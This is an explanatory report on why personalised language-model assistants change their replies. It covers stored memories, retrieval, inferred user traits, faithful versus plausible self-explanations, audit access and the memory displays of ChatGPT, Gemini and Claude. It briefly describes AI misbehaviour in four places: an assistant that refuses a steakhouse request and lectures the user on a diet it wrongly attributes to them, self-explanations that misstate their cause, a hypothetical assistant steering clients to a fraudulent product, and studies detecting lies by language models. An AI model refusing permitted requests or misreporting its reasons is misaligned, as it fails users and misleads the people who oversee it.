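# Explaining why a personalised language-model system changed a user's experience

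## What would count as explaining a change in a personalised system?

Many products built on language models, including chat assistants, are adaptive systems, meaning that they change their behaviour for a user based on what they have recorded or inferred about that user. They keep notes from earlier conversations, infer traits and preferences, and use both to produce replies. Sometimes a change is unwelcome or puzzling, and the user asks for a reason that the designers, meaning the people who build and run the product, may not have.

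*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper about which memories an assistant should keep, gives a hypothetical case. A user is planning a farewell dinner and asks for a fine-dining restaurant, mentioning that a co-worker doesn't eat meat. The assistant's software looks for personal facts worth keeping and stores the line "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later the user asks for a steakhouse for their own birthday. The assistant filters out the beef dishes, warns the user about their diet and refuses to make a useful suggestion.

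An explanation of that refusal has to cover what changed, which information was involved, what caused the change, and whether the change was justified. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Knowing roughly how such an assistant works helps show why.

### The parts of an adaptive system

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is given the text so far, written P(next token | text so far). To write a reply, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different replies. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) gives this as one of several reasons why these models are hard to understand in general terms. The probabilities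 depend on a huge set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted by an automatic training process rather than by programmers writing rules about particular topics, such as steakhouses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers grow a model's specific behaviours more than they design them.

The text so far is the model's context. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. The context includes much that the user never sees, such as the designers' standing instructions and results from other software, and in some current models it can run to a million tokens. Before producing a word, the model converts the context into long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot easily decode, as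 Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges.

An adaptive system adds memory, which is information it keeps from earlier interactions and makes available to the model in later ones. In a simple design, software writes notes after one conversation and copies some of them into the context of the next. The model then works from different text, although its weights haven't changed.

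The recorded profile consists of readable notes, such as the line about the vegetarian user. The inferred user model is what the language model represents as true of the user while it computes a reply, whether or not it is written down. The two can differ. If the assistant had stored no note but had kept the transcript of the first conversation in its context, the model might still have treated the user as a vegetarian, and someone checking the recorded profile would have found nothing wrong.

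### Four questions about one refusal

What changed depends on the comparison. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, observes that a good explanation often answers the question "Why this output rather than that one?" The user with the birthday can make at least two comparisons. If they compare the refusal with the reply they would have got a month earlier, the difference could come from the new note or from a new version of the model. If they compare it with the reply another user gets today to the same words, a new version can't explain the difference, because both users have it. Replies also vary by chance, so one odd answer may not be a change at all. A designer has to repeat the request a few times to check that there is a change to explain.

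The provenance of a reply is the information involved in it, meaning the stored items that were available to the system or the ones it retrieved. If the product keeps a log, the log can show which items these were. For the birthday request, it would list the vegetarian note, and perhaps the user's home city and preference for quiet rooms, but it would not show which of them mattered.

That takes influence, which is how much the reply would have differed had an item been absent or different. Because replies vary, influence is properly a difference between two sets of probabilities:

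P(reply | request, other context, note) compared with P(reply | request, other context)

A counterfactual test runs the system again with one thing changed and compares the results. If the assistant refuses nine times in ten with the note in place and almost never without it, the note has a large influence on the refusal. If it keeps refusing without the note, the designer must look for another cause. The user's home city, in this example, has provenance but probably no influence on the refusal. *ConMem* applies the same test in advance, to decide whether a note is worth storing.

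The note caused the refusal, but a faulty extraction step had caused the note by attaching the colleague's diet to the user. Zhang and colleagues separate such errors in generating a memory from errors in using one. The distinction matters in practice because deleting the note helps this user but doesn't prevent the software from making the same mistake with the next.

Causal evidence alone cannot settle whether the change was justified. The judgement looks easier here because the note is false, but a true note can also change a response in ways that aren't justified. If the user really were vegetarian but wanted a steakhouse for guests who eat meat, the refusal would still be wrong, even though the note was true and had just as much influence. If the note recorded a severe allergy instead, most people would want the warning. Zhang and colleagues work with 1,079 candidate memories that users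 had judged themselves, and users said the system should not store 300 of them. The largest group of problems, 108 cases, was labelled "false memory use". Another 55 involved inferences that went beyond the evidence, and only 15 involved the kind of error behind the vegetarian note, where a fact about one person is attached to another.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the user asks the assistant why it refused, and it answers, "Because you told me you are vegetarian." This is a self-explanation, a model's own verbal account of why it answered as it did. The explanation is plausible, and it identifies the right note if the counterfactual test came out as described above. But it is wrong about where the note came from, because the user never said they were vegetarian.

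In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, a distinction that most later work uses. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the behaviour. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation that is only plausible may be the worst case, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong account of how the model reached it. They also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, which fits the vegetarian answer, since it was right about the note but wrong about where the note came from.

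People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights because they could use them to tell when to trust the answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model arrived at it.

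So researchers need some other measure, but they haven't agreed on one. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* explains that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so each study relies on a proxy, and the proxies rest on different assumptions. Their results can vary from one task or model to another.

Some software can be explained by reading its mechanism directly. If the restaurant finder had a line of code that removed steakhouses for every profile marked "vegetarian", that line would be the explanation. A scrutable profile is meant to offer something similar in an adaptive system. It is a record that users can read and edit, and that the system actually uses to make decisions. The alternative, called post-hoc explanation, is to explain a system's behaviour afterwards when nobody can read its workings.

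Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, the part of a language model that weights some words more heavily than others. Some researchers treated these weights as a direct view of the model's reasoning until other studies cast doubt on them. Even with access to a model's activations, someone still has to translate the numbers into an explanation. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do this by turning activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a sentence about a model deciding to soften bad news can be highly plausible but unfaithful. One minimal check is to scramble the model's learned parameters, because a method that still produces the same explanation was not explaining the model.

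### Who asks, and for what

The user in the example wants to know why the steakhouses have gone and how to get them back. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) list the kinds of question that explanations address, including why, why not, what if and how to. "How to" may be the most useful here, since the answer is to delete one line. In the longer term, users also need to know when to go along with the assistant. Following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong is called appropriate reliance.

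Designers need to find a cause they can repair and know how many other users it affects. A friendly sentence about dietary preferences gives them neither. Liao and Vaughan distinguish a functional understanding of what a system can do from a mechanistic understanding of how its parts produce the result. Functional understanding is mostly enough for the user, but a designer needs at least some mechanistic understanding to decide whether to delete a note, rewrite the extraction step or complain to the model's supplier.

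An auditor examines the system from outside and tests the company's claims about it. The auditor cares less about one spoiled birthday than about how often the software attaches one person's traits to another. A regulator needs findings that hold up when disputed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that this involves evidence whose integrity can be shown, a record of who handled it, and an honest statement of the uncertainty.

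### Two levels of access

How much any of these people can explain depends on which parts of the system they can access. The company that builds an assistant often did not build the model. It may pay to use the model through an API, which takes in text and returns text. A designer at such a company can see everything the product puts into the context, change any of it, and run the request again, but can't access the model's weights and activations, which stay with the laboratory that built it.

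Designers can't see most of the reasoning that many current models write before they answer, although it would be a natural place to look for the reason behind a refusal. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, designers never receive the raw text. They can get a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models they have to ask for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of hiding the reasoning and offering an optional summary. A designer who finds "user is vegetarian, avoid steakhouses" in such a summary is reading one model's summary of another model's text, and would still need to test whether the note made the difference.

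A laboratory that holds the weights can also record activations and train a probe on them, which is a simple classifier that identifies a property such as the user's presumed diet. It can then try steering, or changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Designers who run a model with published weights on their own machines can use the same methods.

The usual labels for these levels are unreliable because different sources define them differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to a product's logs, prompts and stored data but not to the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "gray-box" for a partial view of the model's operation, such as its sampling probabilities or some activation patterns. A designer who has excellent logs and uses the model through a paid interface has grey-box access under the first definition but close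 to black-box access under the second.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to illustrate how deeper access helps. In their example, a financial assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's owner reaches a high-confidence finding, the firm that deployed it a medium-confidence one, and the outside regulator a low-confidence one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels themselves.

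Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors for three tasks and measured the effect of varying their depth of access to a model, number of queries and size. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. For catching a developer who passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to the layer nearest the output was crucial, but deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the auditor's training.

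None of these tasks involved explaining a personalised reply, but counting how often an assistant misattributes a diet resembles the first task, and an outsider with enough queries might do it well. Checking whether the assistant's account of its own refusal is honest looks more like the third.

Evidence also becomes unavailable over time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it by how quickly it disappears, with activations first and the assembled context second. The context is usually lost once the request ends unless someone has logged it. A laboratory with the logged context and the same version of the model can recompute the activations. But if nobody logged the context and the user deletes the vegetarian note before complaining, neither the designer nor the laboratory can establish what text the model received for the birthday request.

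## How do these systems adapt, and why is the cause of a change hard to find?

When a user types "suggest somewhere for my birthday", the product may add several pages about that user before the model starts on a reply. In a system with a full set of memory features, the model computes something like this:

P(next token | designers' instructions, user's instructions, saved memories, background summary, retrieved items, conversation so far)

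A change in any of these pieces can change the reply. Some ways of adapting add no text. The model may infer something about the user from the conversation, and some systems store what they have learned about a user as numbers instead of words. A designer trying to find the cause of a change has to rely on the records these methods leave, and some leave very little.

### The routes from a user's past to a reply

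These systems adapt most directly through instructions that users write themselves. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has a setting called "custom instructions", where users write what it should know about them and how they want it to answer. The product adds that text to the context of every conversation. The text is an exact record of what the user asked for, but users forget what they wrote. Someone who asked for very short answers while travelling may wonder months later why the assistant leaves so much out.

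Saved memories are short notes that the model writes during a conversation, such as the line about the vegetarian user. In ChatGPT, the model calls a small program named "bio" to add each note to a list, and later conversations start with that list in the context. Users can read the list and delete entries, so it is a fairly good record of what the system has stored, though it is less useful for tracing where each note came from. According to OpenAI's announcement of the feature, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", and deleting a chat leaves its memories in place.

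A background summary is a description of the user that software writes from many past conversations. A sentence in the summary may not come from any single remark, and the user may not know when the summary last changed. The record consists of the current version, if the product shows it, and any older versions the designers have kept.

Retrieval works on material that the product has kept whole, such as old chats and uploaded files. A common method converts the request and each stored passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then scores each passage m against the request q, often with the cosine of the angle between them,

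cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

and copies the highest-scoring passages into the context. Unless the designers set a minimum score, the software returns its best matches even when nothing matches well. The original passages survive as a record, but a designer needs a log of the search to know which ones reached a particular reply.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, and it may list some of them under a reply as "Sources". The page also describes a less visible use of memory, in which a remembered location or diet refines a web search. In the birthday example, the word "vegetarian" could be added to the search and remove the steakhouses from the results before the model wrote its reply, which might never mention the user's diet.

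A language model can infer a user's traits from the current conversation without storing anything about them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) reviews earlier research in which models inferred traits such as race, gender, age and social class from names, wording and topics, and adjusted their answers to match. For example, a user who asks about paediatricians and school traffic may get holiday suggestions suited to a parent. The transcript contains the clues but doesn't record what the model inferred from them, and whether anyone can read that from the model's activations is a separate question. The model also makes these inferences afresh in each new chat, so an assistant can treat the same user differently on two days although its memory hasn't changed.

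Finally, designers can train a short list of numbers for each user, called a user vector, from that person's ratings or past messages, and feed it to the model alongside the text. Or they can train a small set of extra weights for each user. If the shared weights are W, the model uses weights W + Δᵤ for user u, where Δᵤ is the adjustment learned from u's history. Either method produces a file that designers can switch off or compare with last month's version. But the file has no readable entry such as "vegetarian", and a single training example can slightly alter many of its numbers. The memory that OpenAI documents for ChatGPT works through text instead. OpenAI may also use people's chats to improve its models, depending on users' settings, but a new model affects everyone who uses it.

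### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has substantially changed ChatGPT's memory twice since launching it. OpenAI began testing the first version, saved memories, in February 2024 and launched it that April. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's history of the feature, the model took notes only during conversations and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. The notes also went out of date, because nothing updated them when the trip was over. In September 2024 OpenAI added a message telling users when ChatGPT had updated its memory.

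On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began to use past conversations as well as the list. In a method OpenAI calls "dreaming," a background process goes through the chat history and selects what to keep, without anyone asking it to remember something. At first, users had no page where they could read the result, but some saw it by asking the model to print its context.

Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's investigation from that spring, describes several sections printed after the saved memories. The first ones listed assumed preferences about how the user liked answers, notes on past topics, and facts about the user. The next contained everything the user had typed in about 40 recent chats, without ChatGPT's replies, and was followed by technical details such as the local hour, the screen size and whether dark mode was on. The evidence for this layout is partly the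 model's own output, which is not fully reliable, and the researcher noticed that the model sometimes moved items between sections when printing them. However, two accounts gave much the same structure.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) came across ChatGPT's new memory by accident, as described in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*. Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the California town where Willison lives. The request had not mentioned the town. The profile that Willison later extracted listed Half Moon Bay as the user's home and recorded a "particular fondness for pelicans". In another chat, Willison had to restart a test of whether a model could work out where a photo had been taken, after realising that the model could get the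 answer from earlier conversations.

OpenAI released a rebuilt version of dreaming in June 2026, as *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 4 June. ChatGPT now writes a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of facts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. It also updates entries over time, so that, in OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, though OpenAI says the summary may omit details. Some users can also switch back to the older list. The new version reached paying users in the United States first and others over the following weeks, so for a while two people with similar histories could have had different memory systems.

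Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test scores for the 2025 and 2026 versions. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. If those scores carry over to ordinary use, ChatGPT still fails to follow many of the preferences it should know about. So when replies stop reflecting a user's preference, the memory may still be stored but have had no effect. In one of OpenAI's test cases, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas and should get vegetarian ones. A system that does well on this test would probably also apply a false note about a vegetarian diet just as reliably.

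### What ChatGPT writes down

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined saved memories in the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it for research. In these files, a standard confirmation message follows each memory update. By searching for that message, Dash and colleagues found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users, and they could trace each entry to the user's message just before it. So where the chat still exists, someone with the raw files can often link a memory to the message that preceded it, which ChatGPT's memory list doesn't show.

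Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search misses requests in other words, such as "keep in mind that", so the true unprompted share may be a little lower. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got nearly the same result from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search covered several languages and allowed for misspellings, but they still found no request behind over 95% of the memory entries. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a feature that relied on strong cues. It also means that users often can't say where a memory came from, because they never asked for it.

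About half of the entries (52%) contained something psychological about the user, such as a fear of failure or a feeling of loneliness. Dash and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort the entries into categories from psychology, and on a sample its labels matched those of two human annotators 93% of the time. But the categories are broad. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a "desire", which includes ordinary preferences and goals, while 14% recorded an emotion.

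Dash and colleagues calculated the share of each memory's words that also appeared in the user's history, and the average was 84%. The study's best-known claim, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users had said, is based on this narrower measurement. The history included earlier memories, so one memory could count as support for a later one. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the average fell to 47%. Word overlap also can't show whether a memory has the facts right. If a user writes that a co-worker is strictly vegetarian, the mistaken note "user is strictly vegetarian" shares most of its words with the message.

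A second measurement handles this problem better. GPT-4o checked each memory against the user's history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess, though the user may have been asking for a friend. Some of the low ratings are probably too harsh, because GPT-4o didn't have access to files that users had uploaded. But if even half of the 9% are real errors, a user with a few dozen memories probably has at least one that is wrong.

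Both studies cover entries written by the saved-memory program, so they provide little evidence about the background profile. Both also use data from before the 2026 rebuild.

### Memories that shape replies they have nothing to do with

Even a correct memory can cause problems when the system uses it where it isn't needed. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this over-personalisation and, in *OP-Bench*, test for it with 1,700 questions about 20 simulated users, based on long written dialogues. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, such as a keen cook's question about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Others test whether the model agrees with a false statement that suits the user's views, or gives nearly the same answer to different questions.

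Hu and colleagues ran six language models on the test, first without memory and then with four memory systems. Memory lowered the overall score in every combination, by between 26.2% and 61.1%. On the unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.94 out of 100 without memory, which is unsurprising because it had no personal information to bring up. It scored 77.61 with plain retrieval and 37.97 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises what it stores. The gap between the two memory systems suggests that summarising a user's past can make the problem worse than plain retrieval does.

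The search step causes part of the problem. The memory systems returned many entries even for questions unrelated to anything stored, and most of those entries had low similarity scores. A stricter cut-off would remove many of them, but it wouldn't help with questions that only sound personal. For those questions, MemU's retrieved memories had an average similarity of about 80% and still misled the model. Hu and colleagues also found that the models gave memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. The drop in scores is stronger evidence, because there are doubts about whether attention shows how a model reasons.

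Filters that had the model check the memories first, or that condensed them, raised scores by up to 20%, but the filters with the largest gains often made the assistant worse at recalling information it needed. The experiments used research software and mostly small or older models, so the numbers don't transfer to ChatGPT. The test also switches all memory on or off at once, so it shows that memory changed the replies but not which entry was responsible.

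### Do answers follow a user's inferred politics?

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested whether ChatGPT would infer a user's political orientation from stored opinions and answer accordingly. They wrote four opinions typical of Republican voters in the United States and four typical of Democratic voters, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They gave these to ChatGPT as either custom instructions or saved memories, and kept a neutral version with no opinions. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects, such as how to improve the world.

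The researchers had difficulty getting ChatGPT to save the users' opinions to memory. It stored nothing when they repeated the statements up to ten times. After a longer discussion of abortion, it saved the Democratic user's view at the eighth message, and it then saved the same user's support for diversity programmes at the first mention. For the Republican user, 20 messages against diversity programmes had no effect, and the researchers had to write "Remember that I oppose DEI programs". Two users can therefore express their views equally often and end up with different profiles.

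The replies differed in the expected directions. ChatGPT referred more to the economy and local communities when replying to the Republican user, and more to democracy and global problems when replying to the Democratic user. When asked how to improve the world, it suggested church programmes and secure borders to the user with Republican custom instructions. The replies about the effects of climate change were much alike.

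This is suggestive, but the design can't show that the inferred politics caused the differences. For most questions the researchers collected one reply per condition. They asked for news stories on two separate days, and the same account got mostly different stories the second time. The two users with saved memories also had separate accounts, and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suspect that one account had received a new formatting style before the other.

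Their measure of similarity doesn't settle it either. They compared the sets of distinct words in two replies, A and B, using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average was 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic users with saved memories, and 0.23 between two versions of the Republican user, one with memories and one with custom instructions. By this measure, replies to users with the same politics were no more alike than replies to users with opposite politics. The case for an effect depends on how the researchers interpreted the content of the replies, and confirming the effect would require many repeated replies.

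### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Several sources usually influence the same reply. The sign in Willison's picture could have come from the home town in the profile, from the notes about pelicans around Half Moon Bay, or from a recent chat that mentioned the town. If any one of these was enough to produce the sign, removing only one would leave it in place. Each would then appear to have no influence when tested alone, although together they explain the whole effect. Repeating the request can also be unreliable as a test. If the context includes the local hour and the user's recent activity, a designer who repeats the request the next morning gives the model different text.

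Saved memories and summaries often can't be traced back to the original conversation. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an account of putting a memory system into a product, describes how this can happen by accident. When the software merged similar notes, it rebuilt each note's attached information from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of earlier notes that supported it. The team fixed the fault and added an automatic check.

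A note in a memory system can be unsupported even when its source links are intact. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 notes written by two memory systems that cite the passages behind each note. Many notes looked unsupported at first, but a search of the wider conversation history found support for about 60% of these. Between 17% and 21% of all the notes remained unsupported. Some errors come from joining true facts. For example, if a user mentions a move to Boston and a new job, the note may say the user moved because of the job, although nothing in the conversation supports that reason.

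Another problem with background summaries is that the software keeps rewriting them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the risk with an invented user who likes mildly spicy food. The next version of the note says "likes spicy food", a later one says "loves very spicy food", and eventually the assistant recommends ghost pepper wings. No single rewrite looks like a serious mistake. Zaman and Hoque report a similar change in ChatGPT's real memory entries, where passing symptoms became lasting traits.

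Keeping every original conversation doesn't guarantee that a designer can reconstruct an old summary. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a 2026 paper, tested programs that condense their problem-solving experience into memory. The same experiences produced noticeably different memories depending on the order and grouping of the updates. In one test, GPT-5.4 repeatedly condensed the correct solutions to a set of puzzles it had previously solved without any memory, then failed 46% of those puzzles. These memories were about tasks, but a user profile built by repeated summarising could be just as sensitive to order.

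Replies also vary by chance, whichever route the system adapts by. A user who complains has typically seen one reply before the change and one after it. Suppose an assistant mentions vegetarian options in 30% of its restaurant suggestions, whoever is asking. Even with no adaptation, the probability that exactly one of two replies mentions them is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and a user who saw that difference would have good reason to think something had changed.

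When a model infers something about a user while replying, it may leave no record of the inference. In the political test, the researchers never told ChatGPT which party either user preferred. If the answers to the Republican user did change because ChatGPT inferred a political orientation, a designer who searched the saved memories for that orientation would have found only four opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines. None of them mentions church programmes or border security.

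## Do memory lists and source labels show what shaped a reply?

A user who gets an odd reply from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude can check a settings page that shows what the assistant remembers about them. Each assistant can also show some of the personal information behind a particular reply. Both displays help users see where the information came from, but show much less about how it affected the reply. Two of the three companies warn users not to rely on the displays completely, even for identifying sources.

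### ChatGPT's memory summary and Sources panel

ChatGPT's memory summary arrived with the rebuilt memory system in June 2026. It gives the main information ChatGPT has about the user. Users can type a correction, highlight a passage to correct it, or tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place. To remove a fact altogether, a user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, and every chat and file that contains it, and disconnect any app that holds it. Even then, the change can take time to have an effect.

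According to OpenAI's help page, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, details that are "unsuitable for the summary", and details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. So a user who finds nothing about their diet in the summary can't conclude that ChatGPT has no information about it.

The second display, "memory sources", covers single replies. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced it for all ChatGPT models on 5 May 2026. When a reply draws on personal context, a Sources button may appear below it, leading to a list of items such as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Depending on the item, the user can open, correct or delete it, or mark it as relevant or not relevant.

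OpenAI warned at the launch that the panel "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". For example, ChatGPT may search and use many past chats but list only some of the most relevant. Suppose five old chats mention vegetarian food and the panel lists two of them. A user who deletes those two may find that ChatGPT still won't suggest a steakhouse, and may wrongly conclude that the mentions of vegetarian food had no effect.

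Some personal context also falls outside the memory controls. Turning memory off doesn't stop ChatGPT from using limited context for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations. If the setting for referring to past chats is on, ChatGPT may also use the name on the user's account. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Sources panel lists either one.

The panel also describes only one reply at a time. To learn why this month's replies differ from last month's, a user needs to know what the system had stored on both dates. Some ChatGPT plans keep a version history of saved memories, which would help. Shared links to a chat don't include the sources, so an outsider checking the reply sees only the text.

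### How Gemini and Claude compare

In November 2026, Google began rolling out a memory summary for Gemini that users can view, edit and delete. It is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the United States. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes it as a way to check "exactly what Gemini knows about you" in one window. This is a journalist's wording, and it claims more than OpenAI does for its own summary.

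Gemini can also label individual replies. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, a reply that uses facts the user has asked Gemini to save will usually list "Your saved info" among its sources. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar label, "Previous chats", for replies that refer to old conversations. Both pages warn that Gemini may display the label incorrectly. Google's warning therefore covers sources listed by mistake, as well as the kind of omissions that OpenAI warns about.

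Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can use information from a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube accounts. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* promises that users "won't have to guess where an answer comes from", then says that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain what it used. If it doesn't, users can ask, but the answer is a self-explanation, which is a different kind of evidence from a record of what the software retrieved.

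Gemini's "Try without personalization" option comes closer to showing influence. It generates the reply again without personalisation, according to Google's help page. If the steakhouses come back, personalisation is a likely cause of their absence from the first reply. But the option doesn't show which item was responsible, and two replies can differ by chance.

Anthropic makes the strongest claim to completeness. Its *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that everything Claude remembers is in a list of short files, under "Topics", which users can read, edit or delete. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users who turn on storage of these subjects see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive, so they can catch mistakes as they happen.

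Even if that list is complete, it covers only what Claude has saved as memory. Claude can also search a paying user's past chats, so a reply could draw on a health problem mentioned in an old conversation even if the Topics list leaves it out. The user can see these searches during the conversation, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude links to the chats it refers to. The page describes no such link for topics, so a user may be able to read every stored topic without knowing which ones Claude used.

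The same page describes a change that makes old memories harder to trace. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from Claude's memory summary as well, but entries now remain after the conversation they came from is deleted. Users who moved to the new version could export their old memory only until 9 September 2026. Those who didn't export it have no old record to compare with the new one if they now find that Claude treats them differently.

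### Listed items that make no difference

An example in OpenAI's launch post for memory sources shows how hard it is to infer a cause from a list of sources. A user asks which new tea place to try. The reply from GPT‑5.5 Instant mentions the user's regular tea house and taste for Taiwanese teas, recommends a café, and adds that it would suit "post-climb decompression". A past chat about climbing may well have been among the sources. But the model might have recommended the same café even if the user didn't climb, in which case the hobby affected the wording of the reply but not the choice of café.

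The older model's reply, printed beside it for contrast, also suggests somewhere to relax after climbing. In its commentary, OpenAI says only that this reply took account of the user living in San Francisco. If the climbing remark came from the user's history, OpenAI left that out of its short account of what shaped the reply.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured how often a system can recall a fact about a user and still fail to act on it. They used 50 invented users with 20 preferences each, and tested every preference in two ways. The Know test asks about it directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test sets a task in which the preference should matter but doesn't mention it, such as suggesting a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. The language model GPT-5 judged each Act reply against one that the same system's model had written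 without any memory. A reply passed if it took better account of the preference. The main result is the utilisation rate:

utilisation rate = preferences recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems. Four were language models with the whole conversation history in their context, and the other twelve combined GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with different memory systems. Each preference appeared in three versions, with the user either stating it outright, mentioning it in passing (in an email they wanted polished, for instance), or only implying it through their behaviour.

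When users had stated their preferences outright, most systems did well on the Know test and much worse on the Act test. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini with the full history in its context had a utilisation rate of 16.3%. Adding Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, raised the rate to 54.6%. The full history already contained every preference, so much of the gain probably came from putting the preferences in a form the model could use more easily.

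Health and medical preferences had the lowest utilisation rate. Feng and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that stores a user's peanut allergy and then recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

They also looked for the point of failure in the 722 cases where Mem0 could recall a preference but the reply didn't reflect it. First they put the original conversation directly into the context. This fixed 30.7% of the cases, so in those cases Mem0's search had failed to find the right material. Next they supplied the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", which fixed another 53.0%. The remaining 16.2% still failed.

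So in about 69% of these failures, the right conversation was in the context but the reply still did not reflect the preference. A user would have been wrong to take that conversation as the reason for the reply, even if a Sources panel had accurately listed it.

These figures come from a test with invented users. GPT-5 wrote the conversations and judged the replies, though a second model agreed closely with its verdicts. The search for the point of failure used GPT-4o-mini, which is well behind current models. Feng and colleagues think real use would be harder, because each preference in the test appeared in a single passage with little to compete with it. Failing the Act test also doesn't necessarily mean that a memory had no influence, since it can change a reply in ways unrelated to respecting the preference. Still, OpenAI's own 2026 score for following preferences suggests that newer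 systems still have this problem.

### Influences that no list contains

Something the panel doesn't list may still have affected the reply. A panel of this kind lists stored items such as chats, notes and files, but not what the model concluded from them. In the political experiment with ChatGPT, even a perfect Sources panel could have listed only the planted opinions, not any party preference the model inferred from them.

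Inferences from the current conversation are even harder to spot, because the system may have retrieved nothing from memory, in which case the source panel would be empty. An empty panel therefore doesn't prove that the reply was not personalised, and a designer who assumes it does would overlook these inferences as a possible cause.

### What audits of older labels found

Social media companies put similar explanations beside advertisements and videos years before chatbots had them, and researchers have tested the accuracy of some of those explanations.

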